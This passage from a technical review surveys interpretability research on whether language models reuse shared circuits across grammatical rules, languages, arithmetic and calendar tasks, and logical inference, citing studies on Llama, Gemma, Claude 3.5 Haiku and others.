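The circuits for formal and functional tasks were hardly distinct when measured by overlap. Formal tasks shared slightly more edges with one another than with functional tasks, but grouping the tasks by overlap did not separate the two kinds. Every circuit contained all the model's MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to all circuits ran between these blocks. Removing the common edges lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

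When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by cross-task faithfulness (which circuits could perform which tasks), all five formal tasks did form one cluster, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or neurons instead of edges.

The sharing is modest, however. A median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one formal task typically recovers about 11 percent of the model's performance on another, compared with at least 85 percent on its own task. The formal tasks have something in common that functional tasks lack, but the circuit for one formal task usually can't perform another.

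The formal tasks are also varied. Naming the category that roses belong to requires word meanings, not sentence structure, and only some of the other tasks involve agreement. Low overlap among the formal tasks is therefore compatible with the finding that kinds of agreement share units while most other rules do not.

Han and colleagues found a much sharper boundary around language tasks, but they counted only the most important neurons. When they included more neurons, their average overlaps within and between domains came close to those Hanna and colleagues found with edges.

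### Why overlap and faithfulness can disagree

Overlap counts every edge equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each edge affects performance. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 10. Their overlap is only 10/190, or about 0.05, but if the second task depends mainly on those 10 edges, the first circuit will still perform it well.

The opposite can also happen. If the circuits share 90 edges, their overlap is 90/110, or about 0.82. But the first circuit will fail at agreement if the only edge that carries the subject's number to the verb is among the 10 it lacks.

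A difference in size between two circuits also limits their overlap, but not their faithfulness. The circuits for subject-verb agreement and object colors can have an overlap of at most 0.24, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one and can fully perform the smaller one's task.

Hanna and colleagues consider faithfulness an important measure of similarity because it accounts for each edge's importance. But some edges push the model away from the right answer, so a borrowed circuit that happens to omit them can score well without containing the whole mechanism.

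### From syntax trees to a direction for grammaticality

Before most of this work on circuits, researchers looked for grammar with probes. The best-known design is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It tests whether a sentence's syntax tree, a diagram of which words depend on which, is present in the model's activity. For words i and j with activity hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes

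d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

and training adjusts the matrix B until d(i, j) is close to the number of steps between the two words in the tree. If this also works on new sentences, words that are close in the tree are close in some part of the model's activity.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles and found that 85 percent of the 147 studies that used probes recovered syntactic information. Probes did about equally well on all kinds of rule, but the models' own accuracy varied considerably between rules. This is another sign that models don't always use the information a probe finds.

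Graichen and colleagues also found that models good at some rules tend to be good at others, which they take as a sign of a general syntactic ability. But a larger model with more training data would probably do better on every rule even if it had a separate mechanism for each.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a simpler probe to look for something more general than a tree: a single direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, whatever the rule. They averaged the activity for each group and took the difference,

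θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical).

Once the data are centered, the probe classifies a sentence with activity x as grammatical if θ · x is positive. The two averages determine the probe completely, so it has few ways to fit accidental patterns.

They fitted this probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful on a rule if its accuracy exceeded that of probes fitted to shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 points. It succeeded on 13 percent of the rules in the smallest model and 94 percent in Qwen3-14B.

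Li and Kim found that probes fitted to a single grammatical rule also worked on others. When they excluded pairs of rules from the same category, the share of successful tests fell by only 2 to 4 percent on average. They found no signal at the token just before the error, where the two sentences being compared are still equally grammatical.

Li and Kim tested whether the probe detects probability rather than grammaticality, since ungrammatical sentences tend to be unlikely. They reversed the usual relationship by fitting the probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then fail on ordinary sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

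Plausibility also had little effect, with accuracy about 1 point lower on sentences whose verbs had nonsensical subjects or objects. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that syntax and meaning occupy largely different directions. Probes fitted to properties such as plausibility, truth or how easy a sentence is to picture succeeded on grammar in 11.5 percent of tests, compared with 55.9 percent for probes fitted to a grammatical rule.

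These results are good evidence for a common signal of grammaticality, but a common signal doesn't require common machinery. Separate mechanisms for agreement and for the word "any" could each add to the same direction when they detect an error. Li and Kim do not settle what places a sentence on one side or the other, and they did not test whether changing the activity along this direction changes the model's predictions. The signal is also weak. In the five models where it was strongest, successful probes were correct about 67 percent of the time in English, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

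A common direction is also compatible with the separate sets of units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found. Many rules could share a direction that involves thousands of units, even though the 1 percent of units that respond most strongly differ from rule to rule.

### Meaning across languages

Lindsey and colleagues give the clearest picture of how one model handles several languages. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used the same features to represent smallness, the request for an opposite, and largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and led the model to answer "big", "grand" or "大".

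These parts could be changed separately. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a word similar to "small" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

To test how general this sharing is, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output, where the model processes the words of a particular language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English was still the default in one respect, because the shared features for largeness were more directly connected to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

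This example is about meaning. Grammar is harder to share because languages have different rules. For instance, French verbs change with the subject, unlike Chinese verbs.

### Agreement across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their search in Russian and Chinese with Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the range of average overlaps for the kinds of agreement in each language, again as a share of one set.

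| | Other kinds of agreement, same language | Rules outside agreement, same language | Agreement in English | Rules outside agreement in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 22–26% | 16–19% | 9–11% | 5–6% |
| Chinese | 0.5–2.5% | 1.2–2.1% | 0.9–4.0% | 1.1–2.3% |

Russian fits the English pattern, though less clearly. In Chinese, different kinds of agreement overlap at close to the 1 percent expected by chance. Kryvosheieva and colleagues count Chinese as a replication, but the figures support that claim only for rules of the same kind, such as different rules about plural pronouns. Agreement also means something different in Chinese. One kind matches a measure word to the noun's meaning, much like "sheet" in "a sheet of paper", and another is the choice between the written forms of "he" and "she".

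In a further test on subject-verb agreement in 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to overlap more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In the wider set of 90 languages from which these came, overlap ranged from zero between Tamil and Breton to 72 percent between Serbo-Croatian and Czech.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found a similar pattern in attention heads. They asked models from five families to conjugate verbs in 29 languages. Of these, 24 mark agreement in the contrasts tested, four do not, and English does so only in the third person singular. They patched one head at a time to measure how much it mattered in each language. The languages that mark agreement were much more similar to one another in which heads mattered than they were to the other languages.

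English is the most informative case. It was more similar to the conjugating languages in contrasts that involve a form such as "she walks", where English marks agreement, than in contrasts where the verb stays the same. The model and the language are the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from whether the verb has to change. However, the prompts resemble grammar-book entries ("Conjugation of the verb … in present tense"), so the heads might be used more for reciting verb tables than for ordinary sentences.

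Gidi and colleagues also report that the heads two languages share attend to similar parts of the prompt, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they divided the prompt into only three parts (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and most of the attention went to the last. Similar behavior also needn't mean shared parts. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained separately on two languages developed overlapping circuits for naming the recipient in a sentence.

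### Moving one language's grammar into another

Stronger evidence of reuse would come from finding a mechanism in one language and using it to control a model's behavior in another. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) does this with four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and 15 languages, though not every language has every construction.

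They took pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and trained a direction a in the residual stream that controls the choice of verb. If b is the activity on one sentence and s the activity on the other, the intervention is

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a,

where a has length 1. This replaces the part of b that lies along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers then used the direction they had learned in one language to switch between singular and plural in another. They did the same for pronoun gender and for filler-gap dependencies.

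For all three constructions, the directions worked across languages, and did so significantly better than across constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax, but it also occurred between languages with different scripts. Transfer was strongest to and from languages close to many others, and the amount of training text in each language mattered less.

Kumon and Yanaka warn that this training method can overfit. In their English experiments, a trained direction that worked on familiar vocabulary failed on sentences with entirely new words. Boguraev and colleagues partly answer this objection by changing the words the model chooses between, and most transfer remained well above the controls. But they kept the preceding context the same and could not run this check for pronoun gender.

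Boguraev and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on transfer, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in the larger of two models. The four models that Boguraev and colleagues tested are a weak test of the effect of size, because they cover a narrow range of sizes and had different training data.

Li and Kim also tried their grammaticality probes across languages. In two Llama models, probes fitted to English worked almost as well on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese as probes fitted to those languages, but they worked much less well in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Some multilingual models thus have a signal of grammaticality that is common across languages, while others mostly lack one.

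### Where grammar splits

The results on languages depend on whether we look at single units or trained directions. Single units differ more between languages than between rules, so Russian agreement has more in common with other Russian rules than with English agreement. Trained directions show the opposite pattern, and a direction for agreement transfers better to agreement in another language than to a different construction. These results can both be true if a model represents a property such as plural number along similar directions in many languages, while the units that respond most strongly also reflect each language's words and script.

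This makes it unlikely that models use either one mechanism for all grammar or an entirely separate one for each construction or language. Models seem to reuse parts where rules need the same information, such as whether a noun is plural or which earlier word fills a gap. They share less where a rule depends on meaning, as the rule for "any" does, and where a language marks agreement in its own way or not at all.

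Editing a model's grammar may therefore have effects that do not follow textbook categories. Removing the direction for plural subjects in English would probably damage agreement in Italian and might leave the model's handling of English "any" intact. The transfer experiments make the damage to Italian likely, but they switch a direction between two values instead of deleting it, so the side effects of deletion are still unknown.

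## Arithmetic: whether the same addition machinery serves many tasks

People can disagree about whether two grammatical constructions follow the same rule, but it is easier to agree on whether two tasks require the same addition. A plain sum, a question about dates and a column of costs can all require 8 + 6. Researchers can test whether a model uses one adder for all of them.

### Inside a two-digit sum

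Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by an approximate route and an exact one. On the approximate route, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to the stored entry "6 + 9", which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The approximate route can be off by as much as 4 without causing a mistake.

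When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had used the same features as before, so the description was wrong. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it reuses its adder.

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper from March 2025, describes the method behind this account. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a more readable network that imitates them, then traces the computation through that network. A traced route is therefore a hypothesis about the real model until an intervention confirms it.

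### The same entry in tables and citations

In the *Polymer* citation, replacing the "6 + 9" feature with "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, but the model uses more of the adder there than this one feature. Five recognizable features from plain sums appear, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years that end in 0. The model seems to split the founding year into an approximate size and an exact last digit, much as it splits 59. This would explain why the replacement changed only the last digit of the prediction, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the approximate route still pointed to the 1990s.

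The feature was also active in a column of business costs, but this is weaker evidence. Costs there rise by $8,940, from $26,880 to $35,820, so "6 + 9" fits only if the model rounds the increase to 9 thousand.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. It completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9, but they also supply the 9 for the multiplication when other features indicate that the expression continues.

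Lindsey and colleagues started with one feature and looked at texts that activate it. This method can show that the model reuses the feature across texts, but it can't rule out duplication, because it misses any text in which the model adds 6 and 9 without that feature. It also doesn't show how the model recognizes that a text calls for addition.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks first and then looked for what the tasks share. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model Meta released in 2024, questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of numbers up to 100.

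Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle. A model could find the month six months after August by moving halfway around this circle, without using numbers. Llama does have such a circle at the position of the word "August". But at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, a circle of months becomes readable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has already combined its inputs in layer 18. In layer 18 it computes an ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, which later layers convert into February.

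The sum does involve circles, but they follow the decimal system and not the calendar. For periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the model represents a number n as the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The circle with period 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same point, so it records only the last digit. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216. Their sum is 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the point for 4.

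| Period | August (8) | Six (6) | Sum | Numbers at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 4, 6, 8 … |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19 … |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 … |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14, 34, 54, 74 … |
| 50 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14, 64, 114 … |

Below 100, only 14 appears in every row. The circle with period 100 could identify 14 by itself if it were precise enough, but 13 and 14 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, suggests that the small circles help the model tell neighboring numbers apart.

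### Moving sums between tasks

Feucht and colleagues searched each task separately for a small subspace (at most 16 directions out of 4,096) that holds the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They tested each subspace by replacing its contents with those from another prompt. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from a prompt that starts with October into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

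Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could replace either input in this way. Just after it, replacing the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now replace the answer. The pattern was similar in all four tasks, which suggests that this block combines the two inputs in each of them.

When they then moved the model's activity for the result of a plain sum into a calendar question, the model converted it into the expected month, weekday or hour at least 40 percent of the time. For months, the transfer worked about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

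In the other direction, inserting the activity from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. Over 60 percent of insertions from month questions produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Two questions with the answer March produced different numbers when one had a sum of 3 and the other a sum of 15.

These transfers are strong evidence of reuse. Feucht and colleagues fitted each subspace to only one task, so the fitting could not have created the connection between tasks. Reuse would also explain the stray 114. All the periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle, and the model must represent hundreds in some other way. The researchers suggest that it doesn't do so for months, where sums never get that large.

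### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP block in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected those whose output lies largely in the subspace that holds the answer, which gave 28 neurons for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for the calendar tasks were among the 28. The overlap index with plain sums is therefore about 0.86 for hours, 0.57 for months and 0.54 for weekdays. The neurons missing from the month and weekday sets belong to the larger circles, which small sums don't need.

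The researchers then set these 28 neurons to zero, or kept them and set the rest of the block to zero.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in this block | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months (1 to 12 later) | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays (1 to 7 later) | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours (1 to 24 later) | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

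The same 28 neurons clearly matter in all four tasks, but they don't do all the addition, because accuracy without them stays far above guessing. When only these 28 are active, most errors occur on sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons for the larger circles. The ablations cover only questions that require addition, so they show that the neurons are reused but not whether they are specialized for addition. Zeroing them might also damage unrelated abilities.

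Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Llama's neurons can do this because each one multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. On hour questions, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading comes mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. On plain sums, the same neurons receive their inputs in a somewhat different form, with both readings mixing the two numbers.

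The researchers also trained probes to find the circles in plain sums, then used the probes' directions to set a new sum in calendar questions. On average, the answers moved to the intended month, day or hour, but only when the circles were made ten times their natural size. The method mostly failed on "three months after January" but mostly succeeded on "seven months after January". Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

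### Where the calendar tasks go their own way

Llama is much worse at converting sums into months than at adding. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent of them when the sum was larger and the answer fell in a later year. If it moved around a circle of months to find the answer, passing from December to January should not make it less accurate.

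Many of these errors occur after the addition. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and inserted the model's activity from those questions into plain sums. In 63 percent of cases the model then produced the correct sum (30 in this example), so it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month (June).

Turning 30 into June means taking the remainder after division by 12. Llama does this better for months than when a prompt explicitly asks for a sum "mod 12", although both require the same operation. The model seems to have learned the skill for the calendar and to be unable to apply it elsewhere. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not study how the conversion works.

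Weekdays raise a different problem because they have no standard numbering. Transfers into plain sums fitted best with Monday as 5, but steering with the probes worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge they don't understand the model's numbering.

Accuracy also depended heavily on wording. On months, it fell from 81 percent to 51 percent when the question asked about a birthday, and to 19 percent when it asked when a pregnant woman would give birth. Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy in each case, so the adder seems to contribute regardless of wording. The model may often fail to pass the right numbers to the adder or to use its result, which is the routing problem Csordás and colleagues described.

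All these findings come from one model and from questions that count forward. The model might use different machinery to answer a question such as "What month is four months before July?"

### Digits, number words and word problems

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares ten tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three tasks require calculation: expressions in digits ("2 * 1 + 3"), the same expressions in words, and school word problems. Two require only translation, from digits into words or back. Two involve parsing, which here means finding either the part of an expression to calculate first or the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. The rest are language tasks that Hanna and colleagues also used, such as subject-verb agreement.

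For each task, the researchers scored the connections between components using attribution patching and kept the highest-scoring 2.5 percent as the circuit. Overlap between circuits was generally low, but it was relatively high between calculating in digits and calculating in words, and between the two translation tasks.

Cross-task faithfulness separates the tasks more clearly. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B, with a row for each circuit and a column for each task it was tested on.

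| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Word problems | Spelling out | Parsing sums | Parsing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Parsing sums | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
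| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The circuits for digits and number words are almost interchangeable. On sums written in words, the digit circuit scores 0.53 and the number-word circuit scores 0.57. The agreement circuit, which has nothing to do with arithmetic, still scores 0.23, so only the part of a score above that baseline is evidence of shared arithmetic.

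Calculating and spelling out are less distinct than Kisako and colleagues suggest. The digit circuit does poorly at spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", scoring 0.40 against 0.98 for the task's own circuit. But the spelling circuit scores 0.48 on sums, against 0.60 for the sums' own circuit. The researchers think this is because circuits of a fixed size include connections that spelling doesn't need. When they instead used the smallest circuit that could do each task well, the spelling circuits transferred less.

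The digit circuit's score of 0.80 on the word problems is weak evidence for a shared adder, because the spelling circuit, which does no calculation, scores 0.78 and does better than the digit circuit in Llama-3.1-8B (0.69 against 0.60). Much of what these tasks share may therefore be reading numbers. Each pair of word problems also differs in the numbers it gives, so a circuit can get part of the score by passing those numbers along. The models got only 11 to 37 percent of the word problems right, but they had to answer immediately, so we can infer little from these scores about models that can write out their steps.

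Parsing sums and parsing sentences share almost no machinery. Each circuit does badly at the other's task (0.14 and 0.18), although both tasks require finding which parts of a string belong together. The circuit for parsing sums is also no better at calculating than the agreement circuit. A person works out "6 + 2 * 5" by first finding "2 * 5", but these models don't seem to use their sum-parsing circuit for that step when they calculate. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may work on several terms at once.

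### A bag of heuristics

Some researchers doubt that models have an adder in any ordinary sense. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each middle and late MLP block were enough to account for most of the performance on these prompts.

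Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Other rules depend on whether the first number is even or whether one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Each rule also favors wrong answers, but many of the rules that apply to 226 − 68 favor 158, so it ends up with the highest probability. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and a list of memorized answers.

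The researchers matched 91 percent of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers, which started at 95 percent, by an average of 29 percentage points. Removing neurons of several relevant types did much more damage. The prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the prompts it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

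The researchers derived the types of rule from their own inspection of the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may overlook an organization that doesn't look like a familiar rule. For example, a neuron that responds to every fifth result could implement an isolated rule or be one part of a circle.

About 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, so addition, subtraction, multiplication and division share some neurons but far from all. Every prompt had the same format, so the study shows how the models calculate in that format but not whether they use the same neurons to calculate with months or costs.

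### One circuit for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found more order. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in a single position, such as the 7 and the 1 in 347 + 231. While the model worked on that sum, they replaced the activity of the units neurons with the same neurons' activity on 261 + 512. The correct answers are 578 and 773, so if these neurons control only the units digit, the model should answer 573.

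In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced exactly the predicted number in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The rates in the larger Llama 3 70B were about half as high. The replacements worked at these rates even though both models read a number such as 347 as a single token, so its digits aren't separate in the input.

In Llama 3 8B, about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the circuits, so the circuits are not small. The main tests also left out sums that require carrying, where the digits are not independent, but Baeumel and colleagues report that the same mechanisms handle carrying too.

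Addition and subtraction shared few of their most important neurons. Of the top 100 neurons per layer for each operation, 19 percent were the same for the units digit, 9 percent for the tens digit and 20 percent for the hundreds digit. Chance would produce less than 1 percent overlap, so the circuits are related, but most of the top neurons serve only one operation.

### Arithmetic and memorized text

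A study from Goodfire in October 2025 connected arithmetic with memorization. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divided a model's weights according to how much ordinary text depends on them. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ is a direction in the activity that enters the matrix and uᵢ a direction in what leaves it. The importance of a piece is λᵢμⱼ. Here μⱼ measures how much activity typically lies along vⱼ, and λᵢ how strongly the prediction error responds along uᵢ. The product estimates curvature, or how sharply the error rises when that part of the weights changes, averaged over many texts.

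The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in the MLP blocks of late layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

| Kind of task | Performance kept after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
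| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorized its arithmetic or relies on narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They do not rule out that it also has a delicate structure for arithmetic.

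A model can use the same adder for every sum even if few texts depend on that adder. If one piece of the weights has a curvature of 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its average curvature is 0.01, well below that of a piece with a curvature of 0.1 on every token. The average is the same whether the rare tokens all come from one memorized passage or from every sum in the training data. Low average curvature therefore shows that few texts depend on a piece, not that the model has a separate piece for each kind of text. The results on facts fit this explanation, since accuracy fell by up to 78 percent on the least common relations, such as who runs a company, but changed little on the most common ones.

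The location of the edit also matters, because Llama-3.1-8B has computed the sum by layer 18 and later layers turn it into an answer. If OLMo-2 7B works similarly, deleting weights in layers 23 to 25 might damage its ability to output the sum more than its ability to add.

### How a piecemeal adder can still be shared

How an adder works inside and how many tasks use it are separate questions. If a model represents "August" in the same internal form as the digit 8, every rule it uses to add 8 also applies to August, however crude or numerous those rules are. A network can also have an orderly adder and still learn a second one for other inputs, as the small networks of Csordás and colleagues seem to have done.

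Two of the 28 neurons in Llama illustrate the first case. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. On its own, each is a heuristic of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. But each neuron's activity follows a similar pattern for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse.

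The three accounts of addition in Llama may describe some of the same neurons, since Llama 3 and 3.1 are closely related. Neurons for the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would look like a units circuit to someone studying digits, and like rules about remainders to someone classifying neurons one by one. But in the account based on circles, the outputs of neurons with the same period also combine into an arrow that points to the right remainder. Unrelated rules would not need to combine in this way. However, the circles explain 28 neurons in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues found important neurons in 16 layers, and many of their rules concern ranges of numbers, which small circles can't represent.

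Goodfire attributes the sharing to limited space, since a model with a fixed number of weights benefits from using the same ones for several related tasks. The experiments on Llama do not test this explanation, but it is consistent with what Csordás and colleagues found, which was that sharing increased when their networks ran out of unused weights. If the explanation is right, there should also be less sharing for operations that are common enough in the training data to justify their own neurons, and subtraction may be one of these.

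One way to connect these findings would be to remove the neurons that apply to 8 + 6, among those Nikankin and colleagues identified on bare sums, and then ask the model which month comes six months after August. If other tasks also use this piecemeal adder, the removal should make February less likely as the answer, just as it makes 14 less likely for the sum.

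## Logic: whether inference is separate from subject matter

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and this depends on the argument's form, not its subject. A logic module would have to make the same inference about robins, whales or the letters A and B, much as Llama's adder works whether the prompt contains "8" or "August".

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives examples of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, all birds have feathers and robins are birds, so robins have feathers. This argument is valid and its conclusion is true. Another has the same form: all mammals walk and whales are mammals, so whales walk. This argument is also valid, but its conclusion is false because the first premise is false. A mechanism that ignored subject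 matter would judge both arguments valid with equal confidence.

It would also reject two arguments of another form. The first is that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. This flaw is easier to see in the second argument, which is that all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. A model that judged only by plausibility would accept the arguments about robins and roses and reject the other two, so it would be right about two of the four. Researchers call the influence of plausibility on judgments of validity a content effect.

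### A circuit for completing syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They drew the letters at random and counted an answer as right if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

The model initially favors the wrong answer, B, because some early heads continue repeated sequences and B came after "A are" the first time. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises. A head near the middle of the model uses this information to lower the probability of B, and later heads copy C to the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, unlike the way a trained person applies a rule of inference.

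These heads were necessary for the task, and sufficient when all other heads were fixed at their average values. But the test compares only B with C, so a model could pass it by avoiding the repeated word, without using the meaning of "all".

The results on other syllogisms also count against a general logic module. GPT-2 Medium reached 60 percent accuracy on only four of the 15 valid forms tested, and none of those four contains a negation. On seven forms it scored 24 percent or less. The same circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms it handled well, so the model does reuse it, but across a narrow range of forms.

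### Finding the rule, then the facts

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on a task with more steps. The prompt contains two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the truth values of A, B and D, and a question about C. The model has to begin its proof with the fact that determines the answer.

Four families of attention heads do most of the work:

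1. Rule-locating heads attend to the rule that ends in C.
2. Rule-moving heads carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads attend to the letter that the proof should start with.

In Gemma-2-9B, 13 attention heads recovered 94 percent of the model's preference for the right letter, and removing any one family of these heads destroyed most of that preference. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B clearly reuse the same rule-locating and decision heads when the proof needs the rule again a few words later. Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on this task alone, which were almost perfectly accurate but mixed the steps together.

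Most of these heads might not be specific to logic. Any question about a text requires finding the relevant sentence and copying from it, and only combining the rule with the facts requires logic. The best candidates for heads that do this are in Gemma-2-27B, which solved problems with "and" as well as "or". Some of its heads attend to these words and strongly affect the answer when one word is swapped for the other.

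*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 11 rules of propositional logic in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A prompt might give the values of A and B as facts, define C as "not A or not B", and ask for C. The facts mattered most in early layers, the definition in middle layers and the question in late layers.

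Chen and colleagues also found heads that attend to the words "True" and "False". Ablating 64 of these in Qwen3-14B reduced the gap in probability between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads with no assigned role slightly increased it. Heads were much less clearly specialized in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The three stages are also coarse, since a model could apply two rules through the same stages but use different heads in each.

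The three studies differ in how far they varied the prompts:

| Change | Kim and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Circuit survives other letters, and numbers | Circuit holds across different letters | Stages hold across different letters |
| Wording | Circuit survives "Each … is" in place of "All … are" | One fixed template | Stages survive putting the definition before the facts; ordinary sentences untested |
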